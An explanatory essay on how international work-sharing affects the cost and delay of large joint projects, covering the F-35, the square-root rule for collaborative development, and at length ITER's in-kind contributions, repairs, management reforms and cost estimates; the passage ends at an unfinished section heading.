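The United States tried to avoid fixed work-shares on the F-35. Its foreign partners helped pay for development, but their companies had to compete on "best value" for subcontracts from Lockheed Martin, the American prime contractor. British firms did well under this rule. They make about 15% of each aircraft by value, although Britain plans to buy only 138 of more than 3,000.

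Politics still influenced some of the work. Italy and Japan, for example, have their own final assembly lines. But the United States could change suppliers without asking every partner. When it expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, it moved the Turkish firms' work elsewhere. The Pentagon put the cost at more than $500 million. The United States had this freedom because it was by far the largest customer. Britain paid about 10% of the cost of an early phase, and the National Audit Office judged that this gave it only limited influence. Equal partners would find it harder to accept such an arrangement.

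Under best value, the F-35 was still late and expensive. *MoD must address deficiencies in F-35 fighter jet programme*, a summary of a 2025 National Audit Office report, describes delays and lower availability than expected, though it attributes these to British shortages of staff and infrastructure as well as to the international programme. The auditors put the whole-life cost to Britain at £71 billion, compared with the defence ministry's figure of £18.76 billion. Much of the gap arises because the two figures count different things, so it does not measure an overrun.

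### The square-root rule

Defence economists have an old rule of thumb that the total cost of developing a weapon grows with the square root of the number of partners. If one country could develop an aircraft for *C*, then *n* countries together would spend

*C* × √*n*,

and with equal shares each would pay *C*/√*n*. Suppose an aircraft would cost one country €10 billion to develop. Four partners would spend €20 billion, twice as much, but each would pay €5 billion, half the cost of developing it alone. Nine partners would spend €30 billion and pay €3.3 billion each. Each extra partner makes the programme more wasteful overall but cheaper for everyone in it, which helps to explain why governments keep choosing joint programmes.

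The National Audit Office compared the estimated cost of joint and national development for five British programmes. The last column adds the square-root rule's prediction.

| Programme | Partners | Joint cost as % of national cost | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Tornado | 3 | 161 | 173 |
| Merlin helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
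| TRACER armoured vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |

The match is very close, but it is weak evidence for the rule. Officials estimated the figures when they approved the programmes, and may have used the rule, or something like it, to do so. Nobody built the national alternatives, so the auditors could not check what those would have cost.

The rule also assumes equal shares. Britain's 33% share of Eurofighter development would come to about 65% of the estimated national cost (0.33 × 196%), so it expected to save roughly a third instead of half.

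### Tests of cost and delay

The National Audit Office also surveyed the managers of all 64 joint programmes in which Britain took part in 1998–99. Development programmes had overrun by a net £1.3 billion, and the managers blamed £145 million of this on cooperation. The report gives this as 2%, but £145 million is about 11% of £1.3 billion. Of the £145 million, £100 million came from redefining the Eurofighter because Germany was worried about its cost.

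But officials had expected joint development to cost 41–96% more than a national programme, so the baseline already included much of the extra cost.

They were worse at predicting delays. The 36 joint programmes still in procurement were on average 28 months late, and managers attributed about 11 of those months to cooperation. Waiting for partners to commit to the next phase or find money for it added 110 months of delay across seven programmes. Weak industrial organisation added 78 months across six, including 19 on a naval missile system whose prime contractor was a joint venture set up for the project. The survey relied on the judgement of managers, who may have found it convenient to blame foreign partners. It also had no comparison group of national programmes.

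Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, tested the common belief that programmes become inefficient with more than two partners. They found no evidence that extra partners lengthened development, either in a small regression or in a comparison of Airbus with Boeing. They admit that poor data made the idea hard to test, and a small sample could easily miss a delay of several months. Their result also concerns time and does not refute a rule about cost, because a joint programme could finish on schedule by paying for duplicate teams.

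The Rafale is a rough comparison for the Eurofighter. France developed it alone after talks on a joint European fighter failed in the 1980s. It entered service with the French navy in 2001 and the air force in 2006, while the Eurofighter entered service in 2003. Working without partners was therefore not enough to produce a fighter quickly. However, France slowed the Rafale partly to save money, so the dates do not show how quickly a national programme could have gone.

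France's audit office nevertheless recommends limiting joint programmes to two or three partners and choosing a single prime contractor, according to Defense News' *Is European cooperation a drag on arms programs* (2018). The evidence for choosing a single prime contractor is stronger. EPI's four engine makers struggled without a leader, and FCAS broke down even though it had only two main companies, because they could not agree on what leadership meant.

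## How ITER's in-kind contributions work

ITER's seven members are building a single machine, and each contributes mainly by making parts for it. In a joint fighter project, by contrast, each partner buys some of the finished aircraft.

ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that uses magnets to confine a plasma (a gas hot enough for atomic nuclei to fuse). Its fuel will be deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. *Status of ITER* (Abreu and Pitts, 2026) gives the main target as 500 megawatts of fusion power, ten times the power that heats the plasma, for at least 300 seconds. No tokamak has yet released more fusion energy than its heating systems put in. ITER should show whether a fusion power station is feasible and give engineers practice in licensing and maintaining one, but it will not supply electricity.

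### How the members arrived at elevenths

Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States had already produced a detailed design when talks about building ITER began in November 2001. China and the United States joined the talks in February 2003, and South Korea joined that June. Canada left in December, and India joined two years later.

According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), Euratom, as host, was to pay 50% of the construction cost and every other member 10%. With India as the sixth other member, these shares added up to 110%. To keep the same proportions, the negotiators divided the estimated cost into elevenths, five for Euratom and one for each of the others. The extra 10% became a reserve, which members could use only if the Council agreed unanimously. If they used all of it, Euratom would pay 50% of the original estimate and the others 10% each.

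The members agreed on different shares for running the machine: 34% for Euratom, 13% each for Japan and the United States, and 10% each for the other four. During construction, Euratom has three votes in the Council and the others have one each. Decisions that do not require unanimity need six of the nine votes, so Euratom needs three allies to pass one, and the other six members can outvote it if they all agree. Besides the transfer of work, the site bargain with Japan included promises by Europe and Japan of €339 million each for joint fusion projects in Japan.

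The negotiators then split the machine into about 90 packages and assigned them to members, using cost estimates from the international design team. Many of these parts had never been built before, so the estimates were uncertain, but they determined how much credit each member would receive.

### Why members wanted the difficult work

A member can gain rights to the technology in a part without making the part. Under the ITER Agreement, as published by the European Commission, a member that develops something new for ITER must license it to the others free of charge for publicly funded fusion research. It must also offer them a licence for commercial fusion on equal terms. In Physics Today's *ITER cost and schedule still not pinned down*, Bernard Bigot, who became ITER's Director-General in 2015, defended American membership on this basis, saying the United States would pay 9% of the cost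 and get all the knowledge.

Members also wanted to contribute in kind to train their own industries. A member that paid only in cash could have the same free licences, but these do not cover trade secrets that a supplier already had, and workers cannot learn to weld a 440-tonne section of a reactor vessel from drawings alone.

The allocation of packages fits the aim of training industry. ITER needs 24 gyrotrons, powerful microwave sources that heat the plasma. According to the ITER Organization's *Staffing and Financial Data*, Japan and Russia each supply eight, Europe six and India two. Ordering only two gyrotrons from India makes little sense as manufacturing, but it gives the country a reason to learn how to build and test them. All seven members make some of the diagnostics, the instruments that measure the plasma.

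### Units of account

ITER needs a common price list to check that a member has contributed one-eleventh of a machine. The members created the ITER Unit of Account (IUA), worth $1,000 in January 1989. The ITER Organization's *2024 Financial Report* explains that the Director-General revises the unit's value in euros every year using an index of European consumer prices. In 2024 one IUA was worth €2,082. Every package has a value in IUA, and the member that makes the package receives that much credit, regardless of how much the member spends.

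Suppose a package has a credit of 100 but costs the member that makes it 160. That member has contributed 100 towards its share and bears the extra 60 itself. A second member, with lower wages or an easier task, makes another package with a credit of 100 for 80. ITER credits both members equally, although the first spent twice as much, and its accounts show a total of 200 for packages that cost 240.

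The rule gives members a reason to cut costs, since they keep whatever they save. It is also one reason ITER's total cost is so hard to calculate, because the central accounts record the agreed values rather than what members paid their contractors. An older article by the ITER Organization estimated the cost of construction at about €13 billion by extrapolating from Europe's costs, as if all the manufacturing took place there.

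American figures show how much a member's credit can differ from its spending. By the end of 2023 the United States had earned 103,688 IUA for its contributions in kind, or about €205 million at that year's rate. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* puts the American contribution up to then at more than $2.9 billion, adjusted for inflation. Cash payments to the ITER Organization, about €520 million by then, could explain only part of the difference. Much of the American hardware was also unfinished, and members receive credit only as they reach agreed milestones. The accounts therefore reveal little about a member's spending, and the gap does not measure an overrun.

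The usual figure of 90% in kind describes how members supply the machine, not how they have paid so far. By the end of 2024 they had paid €5.35 billion in cash and earned 1.81 million IUA of in-kind credit, worth about €3.8 billion at the 2024 rate. Cash contributions were larger partly because many components were unfinished. Cash also has to cover the actual cost of staff and assembly, while the credit for a component rises only with inflation unless its specification changes.

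By then, Japan had earned 20% of all in-kind credit, more than twice its one-eleventh share. One reason is probably the work that Europe transferred to Japan in the deal over ITER's site, and another is that Japan finished its magnets early.

### From design to assembly

A Procurement Arrangement fixes what a member will deliver, to what specification and for how much credit. The members had signed 121 by the end of 2024. *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012) sets out the terms for several American diagnostics, including an instrument that will shine lasers through the plasma to measure its density. Its credit is 1,723 IUA, about €3.6 million at the 2024 rate.

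The American Domestic Agency, US ITER, is responsible for designing, making and supplying the instrument. It works through national laboratories, universities and companies, and has signed more than 1,000 contracts with them for ITER as a whole. The design must pass a preliminary and a final review, and the manufacturer must then show that it is ready to start production. The laser instrument passed its preliminary review only in 2024, twelve years after the arrangement, though the two sides had agreed from the start to defer parts of it.

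When US ITER reaches a milestone, it requests credit and sends evidence that it has done the work. The ITER Organization has 45 days to reply, and if it does not, the request counts as approved. If the ITER Organization refuses the request, US ITER has 30 days to agree on a recovery plan with it.

ITER's suppliers normally test components in the factory before shipping them. The United States will bear the risk of loss or damage until the instrument reaches the site, although Europe, as host, pays for the last leg from Marseille. After further tests, the ITER Organization will install the instrument with free help from American experts. Some of the optics go into a port plug, a large structure that fills an opening in the vessel. The United States also supplies this plug and must leave room in it for a European camera system.

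If the ITER Organization later finds a manufacturing fault, US ITER must repair or replace the part free of charge. This obligation lasts for two years or until the first plasma, whichever comes sooner. If US ITER cannot deliver at all and the two sides cannot agree on a recovery plan, the ITER Organization can buy the equipment and charge the United States the actual cost, even if that exceeds the credit.

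### The vessel and the magnets

The vacuum vessel, the steel chamber around the plasma, consists of nine wedge-shaped sectors. Korea made four of them and Europe is responsible for the other five. India supplied the shielding blocks inside the vessel's walls. Russia is making the upper ports, which are openings for instruments and heating systems, and Korea is making the lower and equatorial ones.

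Korea made two of its four sectors under its own Procurement Arrangement. It made the other two under a delegation agreement, through a contract that the ITER Organization placed directly. The division of work can therefore change, but only through a new agreement.

On site, workers join each sector to thermal shielding from Korea and two magnet coils, then lower the module into the reactor pit. They will weld the sectors together only when all nine are in place, so one late sector can delay the whole ring. Abreu and Pitts report that by May 2026 Europe had delivered four of its five sectors and planned to deliver the last in September. Korea had delivered all of its sectors by the end of 2024.

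The superconducting magnets include the toroidal field coils, which stand around the ring and confine the plasma, the poloidal field coils, which help shape it, and the central solenoid, which drives an electric current through it. Smaller correction coils compensate for errors in the magnetic field. The table uses the ITER Organization's figures for 2024.

| Magnet | Who makes the conductor | Who is responsible for the coils |
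|---|---|---|
| Toroidal field, 18 coils and a spare | Japan 25%, Europe 20.2%, Korea 20.2%, Russia 19.3%, United States 7.8%, China 7.5% | Europe 10, Japan 9 |
| Poloidal field, 6 coils | China 65%, Russia 21%, Europe 14% | Europe 5, Russia 1 |
| Central solenoid, 6 modules and a spare | Japan | United States |
| Correction coils, 18 | China | China |

Japan also made the steel structures for all the toroidal coils. A coil wound in Europe could therefore need conductor from several members and a structure from Japan. Each coil weighs 360 tonnes and is 17 metres tall, so its parts had to fit together precisely despite their size. All 19 coils had arrived by December 2023. Six members were evidently able to divide the work on one magnet, but the deliveries don't show what the coils would have cost from fewer suppliers.

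A member does not always make everything it is responsible for. Europe's share includes five poloidal field coils, but Abreu and Pitts list one of them as Chinese. A Domestic Agency can sometimes buy from a better or cheaper supplier abroad if its government accepts the loss of work at home.

### Design changes and the Reserve Fund

Fixed credits cause trouble when the ITER Organization needs to change a design. Both sides must sign any amendment to a Procurement Arrangement, and the Domestic Agency then has to renegotiate with its manufacturer, who will want more money. The ITER Organization can raise the credit for the package, but credit is an entry in ITER's accounts and does not pay the manufacturer. The Domestic Agency has to find the money in a national budget that its government may have fixed years earlier. The agency therefore has good reason to resist the change, while the ITER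 Organization has less reason to limit its requests for improvements, because it does not pay for them.

In 2015 ITER set up a Reserve Fund, controlled by the Director-General, to compensate Domestic Agencies for the cost of changes that the ITER Organization requests. The ITER Organization's *2015 ITER Financial Report* describes the fund's purpose as reducing the risk that unavoidable design changes will delay the project further. Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, uses its money from the fund to pay for change orders in its contracts, according to its *Resource Estimate Plan*, so the money can reach the firms that do the extra work.

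Suppose the ITER Organization asks for a change that raises the cost of one package in the earlier example from 160 to 180. Without the fund, the package's maker would pay the full 180. With the fund, the maker pays 160 and the fund pays the other 20. If members finance the fund in their usual shares, Euratom provides about 9 of that 20, and each of the other members, including the maker, provides a little under 2.

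The fund does not cover the original overrun of 60, because the ITER Organization did not cause it. This can lead to new disputes, because a Domestic Agency can save money by showing that a cost increase resulted from a central change and not from its own contractor's mistakes.

It is hard to tell how much time the fund saved, because ITER made several other reforms that year. In June, it announced an Executive Project Board that brought its directors together with the heads of the seven Domestic Agencies (ITER Organization, 2015). The people who would carry out a change could now discuss it regularly without waiting for the Council. Bigot (2015) also lists work to finalise and stabilise the design of critical components, which should have left fewer changes to pay for.

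### The case for contributing in kind

Contributing in kind makes it easier for countries with different economies to share a project. If a member's currency loses 20% of its value against the euro, a payment in euros costs it 25% more in its own money. If it builds components at home instead, the wages it pays stay the same, although imported materials may cost more. A country with low manufacturing costs also pays its own prices instead of Europe's. Because the IUA values are fixed in advance, members do not have to renegotiate their shares whenever prices or exchange rates move.

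Some evidence suggests that members have gained useful suppliers. Korean industry made twice as many vessel sectors as its original arrangement required, and a consortium led by a Chinese institute won the contract to assemble parts of the divertor, the system that removes heat and waste from the plasma. Abreu and Pitts, who work for ITER, describe the result as a de facto global supply chain for fusion. Two successful suppliers are not enough to show that the experience was worth its cost, but a central buyer using one manufacturer for each part would have trained fewer firms.

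American contracts for ITER have gone to 46 states and the District of Columbia, which should help to win votes in Congress. Still, in 2015 a US Senate committee passed a bill that would have denied ITER the whole $150 million requested for the following year, but the House of Representatives voted to provide the full amount.

The ITER Agreement makes it difficult for members to leave. It came into force in October 2007, and no member could give notice of withdrawal for the first ten years. Euratom, as host, has no right to withdraw. A member that leaves still owes its contribution to construction, and if it leaves after ITER starts operating, it must also pay its share of the decommissioning. But the Agreement cannot force a parliament to approve the money each year, so a member can stay in the project and still fall behind on its contributions.

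Russia has remained a member of ITER since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The number of Russian nationals on ITER's staff rose from 68 at the end of 2021 to 93 at the end of 2024, and Russia continued to send components, including 13 lorryloads of switching equipment in 2024. It is the only supplier of this equipment, part of which protects the magnets by draining their energy in an emergency. The other members therefore had a strong reason to keep Russia in the project, but they would have had no quick replacement if it had stopped delivering.

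## Where ITER's delays and extra costs came from

When the members signed the ITER Agreement in 2006, they expected to finish the machine in 2016. ITER now plans to start research in 2034. Some of the delay came directly from having the members build the parts, but much of it came from optimistic schedules, new technology and manufacturing faults that could have happened in any project.

The table shows how ITER's plan changed. The original figures come from Science (2014) and Physics Today's *US taking a hard look at its involvement in ITER*. Most of the 2010 and 2016 figures come from Physics Today's account of an independent review, and the 2024 figures come from Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike*.

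| Plan | First operation | Deuterium-tritium operation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2006) | 2016 | – | About €5 billion |
| 2010 baseline | 2020 | 2027 | About €13 billion, extrapolated from Europe's share |
| 2016 baseline | December 2025 | 2035 | €18–22 billion up to first operation |
| 2024 baseline | 2034 | 2039 | About €5 billion more |

The most recent delay is less severe than the change in the date of first operation suggests. Under the 2016 plan, ITER was to produce its first plasma in 2025, but only by putting off work on components it needed for later experiments. Under the 2024 plan, ITER will start with a more complete machine that can run its magnets at full strength and do useful research with deuterium. First operation slipped by nine years between the two plans, but deuterium-tritium operation, the real purpose of the machine, slipped by four. ITER does not expect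 to reach its main target, ten times as much fusion power as heating power, until 2044.

The dates set in 2016 were uncertain from the start. The independent review committee, 14 people led by the physicist Albrecht Wagner, called 2025 the earliest possible date and warned that the estimates contained no contingency and could not yet "be considered to be reliable". It gave 2032 for deuterium-tritium operation, assuming that members could pay whatever the work required. Nuclear News' *Stress corrosion cracking and welding nonconformities are behind ITER’s fresh delays* (2022) gives 2035 for that step in the schedule approved in November 2016. Limits on the members' budgets may explain the three extra years.

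Any procurement method can produce an optimistic schedule, but in-kind supply makes a realistic one harder to write, because the central planners need dates from seven agencies and each agency needs to know when the others will deliver. GAO found in 2014 that the US Department of Energy could not set a baseline for its own part of ITER, partly because its estimates depended on an unreliable international schedule.

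### Why estimates of the total cost differ

In April 2018 Paul Dabbar, the US Department of Energy's undersecretary for science, told senators that building ITER would cost $65 billion. ITER stood by its own figure of $22 billion. According to Physics Today's *ITER disputes DOE’s cost estimate of fusion project* (2018), Dabbar also called ITER's estimates "reasonable".

The department had taken the highest estimate for the American share, $6.4 billion, and scaled it up to the whole project. The United States is responsible for one-eleventh of ITER, so multiplying by 11 gives about $70 billion, close to the department's figure. But the American estimate included a contingency of nearly 50%, whereas Japan, China and South Korea included none. Without the contingency, the American share would be about $4.3 billion and the total about $47 billion.

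An estimate based on Europe's share is much lower. The EU expected to pay €11.7 billion up to 2035, including a 10% contingency, which implies about €25.6 billion for the whole project, or $32 billion at the exchange rate at the time. Bernard Bigot, then ITER's Director-General, said the real cost would be lower because China, India, Russia and South Korea pay 15–20% less than Europe for manufacturing. Those four members are responsible for 36% of the project, so their lower prices would reduce the total by only 5–7%, to roughly €24 billion.

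The figures probably also cover different periods. Physics Today's *The US should remain in the ITER project for now* (2016) reports that ITER had estimated the project's cost up to first plasma at $20–25 billion. Bigot's $22 billion falls within that range, while the European figure covers another ten years.

A third total, about $20 billion, comes from the Congressional Research Service, which starts from $10 billion and adds $5.2 billion each for the 2016 and 2024 revisions. The 2016 increase is almost the same as the extra €4.6 billion that the Wagner committee confirmed, which covered only the ITER Organization's own costs. So the total probably leaves out much of the growth in the cost of the members' components.

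In-kind supply causes this confusion about ITER's total cost, because members do not tell the ITER Organization what they actually spend. If the Organization bought everything itself, people could add up the contracts, though they could still argue about contingency.

### The 2013 management assessment

Under Article 18 of the ITER Agreement, the Council appoints an independent assessor every two years to judge whether the ITER Organization is managing the project soundly. An American firm, Madia & Associates, carried out the third assessment in 2013. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) names the three assessors: William Madia, who had run two American national laboratories; Charles Shank, an emeritus professor at Berkeley; and T. J. Glauthier, a former deputy secretary of energy.

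The Council let only its members and a few senior managers read the report. The Council's chair, Robert Iotti, feared that people unfamiliar with the ITER Agreement would take the report as evidence of a major failure. The New Yorker then published a leaked summary, which warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control". The restricted circulation made the evidence hard for outsiders to check, and three Americans may have judged an international body by American standards. But Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) notes that an Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011.

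The ITER Organization could not give orders to the Domestic Agencies, and Science reports that agencies in a dispute sometimes bypassed the central managers and pressured them through their countries' delegates to the Council. The assessors found that politics often swayed the Council's votes and that it acted only when every member agreed, with a devastating effect on cost and schedule. The Agreement requires unanimity for only some decisions, so waiting for every member to agree was partly a habit that the Council could have dropped.

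The assessors also thought ITER had too many senior managers, partly because the nationalities of its staff had to reflect the members' contributions. Osamu Motojima, then Director-General, said this requirement had sometimes stopped him from appointing the best-qualified people. Iotti replied that Motojima had been free to appoint them but had not always resisted political pressure. But Iotti accepted the wider criticism, telling Science that inefficiencies "were built in with the full consent of the parties".

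Soon after he replaced Motojima in March 2015, Bigot gave practical examples in *Nuclear physics*. ITER had completed the building for its largest magnets in December 2011, but it was still idle because contracts for the tools were late. Europe and South Korea were both making sectors of the vacuum vessel, so each had to build mock-ups and prove its own manufacturing methods. Their contractors also worked to different tolerances. Changing one component affected others, which led to long exchanges between the ITER Organization, the agencies and their suppliers.

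Bigot put the cost of these exchanges at tens of millions of euros. That is small compared with an overrun of several billion, but it may not include the cost of lost time. He concluded that dividing procurement among the members had costs that outweighed its benefits. He knew the project well, but he was also asking the members for more power.

In-kind supply also requires all seven members to be competent buyers. The consultancy Ernst & Young examined Fusion for Energy, the European agency, for the European Parliament in 2013. Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk warns report* (2013) says the consultants found that the agency was not fit to operate when it became independent in 2007 and that its decision-making was still cumbersome. Europe is responsible for nearly half of ITER, so a weak European agency could delay the whole project.

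### What ITER changed from 2015

ITER (2014) announced that the Council had unanimously approved reforms in response to all the assessors' recommendations. The largest changes came the following year. Bigot had accepted the job on condition that he have full authority over the project. Besides the Executive Project Board and the Reserve Fund, he created technical teams of 20 to 50 people drawn from both the central organisation and the agencies, and let staff move temporarily between them.

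Europe reformed its own agency, Fusion for Energy, at the same time. The agency's director resigned in November 2014, according to its *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Pietro Barabaschi, who later became ITER's Director-General, took over as acting director in March 2015.

But the Domestic Agencies remained legally independent, so Bigot still relied on their cooperation. He thought it was too late and too expensive to reverse earlier decisions such as making the vessel in two places. In 2016 the Wagner committee found that the project's performance had improved substantially within a year, but that trust between the ITER Organization and the agencies was "still not deep".

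The divided authority came from in-kind supply, because each agency was spending its own government's money. The other management problems had less to do with in-kind supply, since ITER could have paid for everything in cash and still filled posts by nationality or waited for every member to agree.

### Vessel sectors that did not fit

ITER plans to join the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel with automated welding machines, which need accurately shaped edges. On the first three sectors delivered to the site, the edges varied too much in thickness and position. The machines would have had trouble following them, and in some places the tools would have hit the vessel.

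Each sector consists of four segments. The manufacturers cut the edges on the separate segments and then welded the segments together. Metal shrinks as a weld cools, and *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues* (Noh, 2025) traces the fault to a failure to allow for this shrinkage. The manufacturers could have avoided it by cutting the edges after welding the sector together.

Hyundai Heavy Industries in South Korea completed the first sector. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the sector met all of ITER's technical specifications in factory tests in spring 2020. Seven permanent inspectors and Hyundai's quality staff had checked 45,000 points and 500 manufacturing documents. Five of the inspectors came from ITER's vessel project team, and two represented the French nuclear regulator.

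It is unclear how the sector passed, since ITER's *Key components to be repaired* says its deviations were larger than the specified limit. The inspectors may have cared most about whether the vessel would work as a container. *Evaluation of the functional acceptability of the ITER vacuum vessel* describes the factory test as a check on requirements such as airtightness and structural strength, and a sector can be airtight and strong but still have edges that are hard to weld to its neighbours. ITER's engineers also considered correcting the deviations with specially shaped plates between the sectors, which may have made the deviations seem less serious.

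The fault came from the manufacturers' welding techniques, not from buying the vessel from two members. ITER's *Vacuum vessel repair* reports that all nine sectors had deviations to some degree because the Korean and European manufacturers had used the same techniques. A single manufacturer using them would probably have had the same trouble. Having two suppliers may have complicated the repair, though, since teams had to fix sectors at factories in South Korea and Italy as well as at the ITER site.

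The fault also showed a limit of the 2015 reforms. Bigot had set up a joint team that April to deal with vessel assembly problems before they became serious, but three sectors reached the site before ITER decided that their edges needed major repairs.

### Cracks in the cooling pipes

The second fault was in the thermal shields, which South Korea also supplied. These silver-plated panels sit in the narrow gap between the vessel and the magnets and help keep the magnets at −269 °C. About 23 km of cooling pipe is welded to them.

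Before plating the panels, the manufacturer cleaned them with hydrochloric acid, which left traces of chlorine in tiny pockets beside the pipe welds. Bending and welding had already left the pipes under stress. Together, the stress and the chlorine slowly cracked the metal, which is called stress corrosion cracking. Some cracks were 2.2 mm deep and went through the pipe wall.

These cracks developed over time, so a panel could pass a leak test at the factory and start to leak later. ITER found the first leaks in late 2021, in equipment delivered about a year and a half earlier. It blamed the way the design attached the pipes, which made it impossible to wash out all the chlorine. There is no sign that in-kind supply contributed. A firm working directly for the ITER Organization could have followed the same design and cleaned the panels the same way.

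ITER was still investigating the leaks when it lowered its first complete module into the reactor pit in May 2022. By September, engineers had found cracks in other parts of the shields. Most were less than 0.3 mm deep, but ITER decided it could not risk a leak once the reactor was running. The installed module's shield was trapped between the vessel and two magnets, so ITER had to remove the whole module. ITER made both faults public that November, about a year after finding the first leak. Barabaschi, by then the Director-General, said "There is no scandal here" (Nuclear News, *ITER leaders outline plan for component repairs and replacements*, 2023).

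Noh, Rodilla Hoyo and colleagues, in *Recovery of ITER Sector Modules from Critical Issues*, put the resulting delay at about three years. ITER stopped assembling modules in September 2022, resumed two years later, and placed the first two repaired modules in the pit in April and June 2025. Repairs to the vessel and the shields went on at the same time, so adding their delays together would count some of the time twice.

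To repair the vessel sectors, engineers scanned the edges, added metal where there was too little, and cut them to shape with portable milling machines clamped to the sector. ITER replaced all the pipes on the shields with pipes made of a more corrosion-resistant steel. It began by repairing two shields and making new parts for two others, in case the repair failed. Some panels then corroded further in humid air at a port after a customs inspection. ITER decided to remove the silver from the panels and polish the steel underneath instead.

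### The French regulator

France's nuclear regulator halted assembly in early 2022 by withholding permission to weld the vessel sectors together. To get that permission, ITER has to submit two sets of documents, one on radiation protection and the structure supporting the reactor, and the other on the vessel. Barabaschi's *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* reported in 2025 that ITER had submitted the first set and planned to submit the second in 2026.

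The halt probably added less to the total delay than its length suggests, because the repairs would have stopped assembly anyway. ITER can also install the sectors before it receives permission, because it now plans to weld them only once all nine are in the pit.

Most of the regulator's concerns had little to do with in-kind supply. ITER would have to protect workers from radiation and show that the building could carry the reactor, regardless of who made the parts. The concern about the vessel is a partial exception, because ITER is responsible for components that it did not buy.

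ITER has also proposed exempting the vessel from the European directive on pressure equipment, because the main forces on it will come from magnetic fields. This was still only a proposal in 2025. Barabaschi also describes a plan for approval in stages, in which ITER would update its safety case as it learns from each set of experiments. This could let work proceed before ITER has answered every question about the final phase, but the regulator could also stop the project at several later points.

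### The pandemic, new technology and late payments

ITER blamed part of the delay on the pandemic and later also on the war in Ukraine. Energy Connects' *World’s Biggest Fusion-Energy Project Searches for Lost Memory* reports that both disrupted its supply chains. In-kind supply caused neither event, though depending on factories in so many countries probably made the disruption worse. A single-country project would have had fewer borders to cross, but a shutdown in that country could have stopped all its work at once.

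The same report says that Barabaschi tried in 2023 to bring back retired engineers because ITER had lost much of the knowledge needed to integrate such a complicated machine. Any project that lasts decades loses experienced people. At ITER, the members' agencies and factories also held much of the practical knowledge about components, and the central organisation had less control over whether that knowledge was kept.

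Some components required industries that barely existed. Before ITER, the world produced about 15 tonnes a year of niobium-tin strand, the superconducting wire in its most powerful magnets. ITER needed almost 700 tonnes, more than 45 years of production at that rate. Nine suppliers in six members made it in about eight years, with output peaking at 100 tonnes a year. Here, dividing the work may have saved time by getting several manufacturers to expand at once. A central buyer could also have ordered from several firms, but it would have had to persuade them to invest in a product with few other customers.

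The reactor's design also changed as scientists learned more. ITER had planned to line the inner wall with beryllium, but in 2024 it switched to tungsten, which is less toxic, melts at a higher temperature and wears away more slowly in contact with the plasma. The Congressional Research Service puts the cost of this change at about $1 billion.

ITER switched the wall from beryllium to tungsten for scientific reasons that had nothing to do with who supplied it. By then, manufacturers had finished more than half of the blocks that support the wall. Engineers now have to alter the thickness of the new panels to fit those blocks, and manufacturers have to make new test pieces to replace the beryllium ones. Dividing the wall and its supports among several members probably makes the change more expensive, because each supplier has to prove its new parts separately.

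Members have also slowed ITER by paying late. In 2014 the head of the American agency warned that the $150 million requested for the following year would delay the project further. A Department of Energy official thought the amount was appropriate while ITER had no reliable schedule. By 2018 the United States owed ITER $65 million in cash.

Governments can fall behind on funding under any system, but in-kind supply makes a shortfall harder to manage. If all the money went through the ITER Organization, the organization could postpone the least urgent work. But when one member cuts its own agency's budget, that member's components are delayed, even if work on the rest of the machine depends on them.

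### Performance since the reforms

Barabaschi accepts much of the criticism of ITER's past and writes that the international partnership, along with organisational complexity and political constraints, contributed substantially to the overruns. But he argues that these problems are not inevitable, and that the project has changed since it reorganised, adjusted its main contracts and restored its relationship with the regulator.

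Barabaschi's evidence includes two standard measures of project performance for 2024 and 2025. The schedule performance index divides the planned value of the work completed by the planned value of the work due by then. He reports an index of 1.0, which means ITER was on schedule. The cost performance index divides the budgeted cost of the completed work by its actual cost. He reports an index of 1.1, which means ITER spent about €100 million for every €110 million budgeted for that work.

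These results are good, but they are measured against the 2024 baseline, which ITER's own managers had only just written. Module assembly time is better evidence. ITER took 18 months to assemble a module in 2021, but only 7.5 and 6.5 months for the first two it installed in 2025. The long repair had given engineers time to check their procedures, and ITER had bought a second machine for lifting large components upright so that teams could prepare them in parallel.

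In-kind supply continued throughout this improvement, so it does not prevent ITER from working efficiently. However, the ITER Organization and its contractors assemble the modules after most of the parts have arrived, so this work depends less on the Domestic Agencies than the earlier design and manufacturing did.

Assembly has continued to go well. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported in July that ITER had installed the sixth of the nine modules almost six months ahead of schedule. The seventh followed on 25–26 November, fitting between two others with less than 5 cm to spare on each side, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). ITER expects to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027.

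In November 2025 Science|Business reported that the EU's auditors expected the 2024 baseline, together with inflation and supply problems, to add €4.2 billion to what the EU and Fusion for Energy's other funders must contribute. The EU had budgeted €5.61 billion for ITER for 2021 to 2027. The new baseline also moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The auditors warned that Euratom might not be able to sustain the higher payments, and criticised Fusion for Energy for not properly tracking the new risks.

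Fusion for Energy acknowledged the risks and said it was trying to record them better. It added that the tungsten wall and simpler buildings for handling radioactive parts should reduce some costs and make it easier to show that the reactor is safe.

The ITER Council has broadly approved the 2024 schedule, but it has approved costs only through the end of 2028, and that approval depends on the members' governments. After 2028, ITER will need money for at least five more years of construction before it can start research.

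The remaining work will test the in-kind system again. A Chinese-led consortium will put together the divertor's 54 large assemblies from parts supplied by Japan, Russia and Europe. Europe's first inner targets, the plates that face the plasma on one side of the divertor, are not due until 2027.

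## How much of the delay and cost is due to work-share

The A380, the A400M, Ariane 6 and ITER all had work divided between countries, and all of them ran late. Nobody knows how much of the delay came from dividing the work, because none of these projects was also built with suppliers chosen on merit. It is unclear how long that would have taken, or whether governments would have paid for it.

Comparisons with other projects can help show how much delay and cost work-share causes, provided the projects are similar in size and technical novelty. States tend to share their most expensive and uncertain projects, which often run late whoever builds them. Comparing ITER with an ordinary national project would therefore confuse the effects of work-share with those of size and new technology.

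### How often large projects fail to meet their targets

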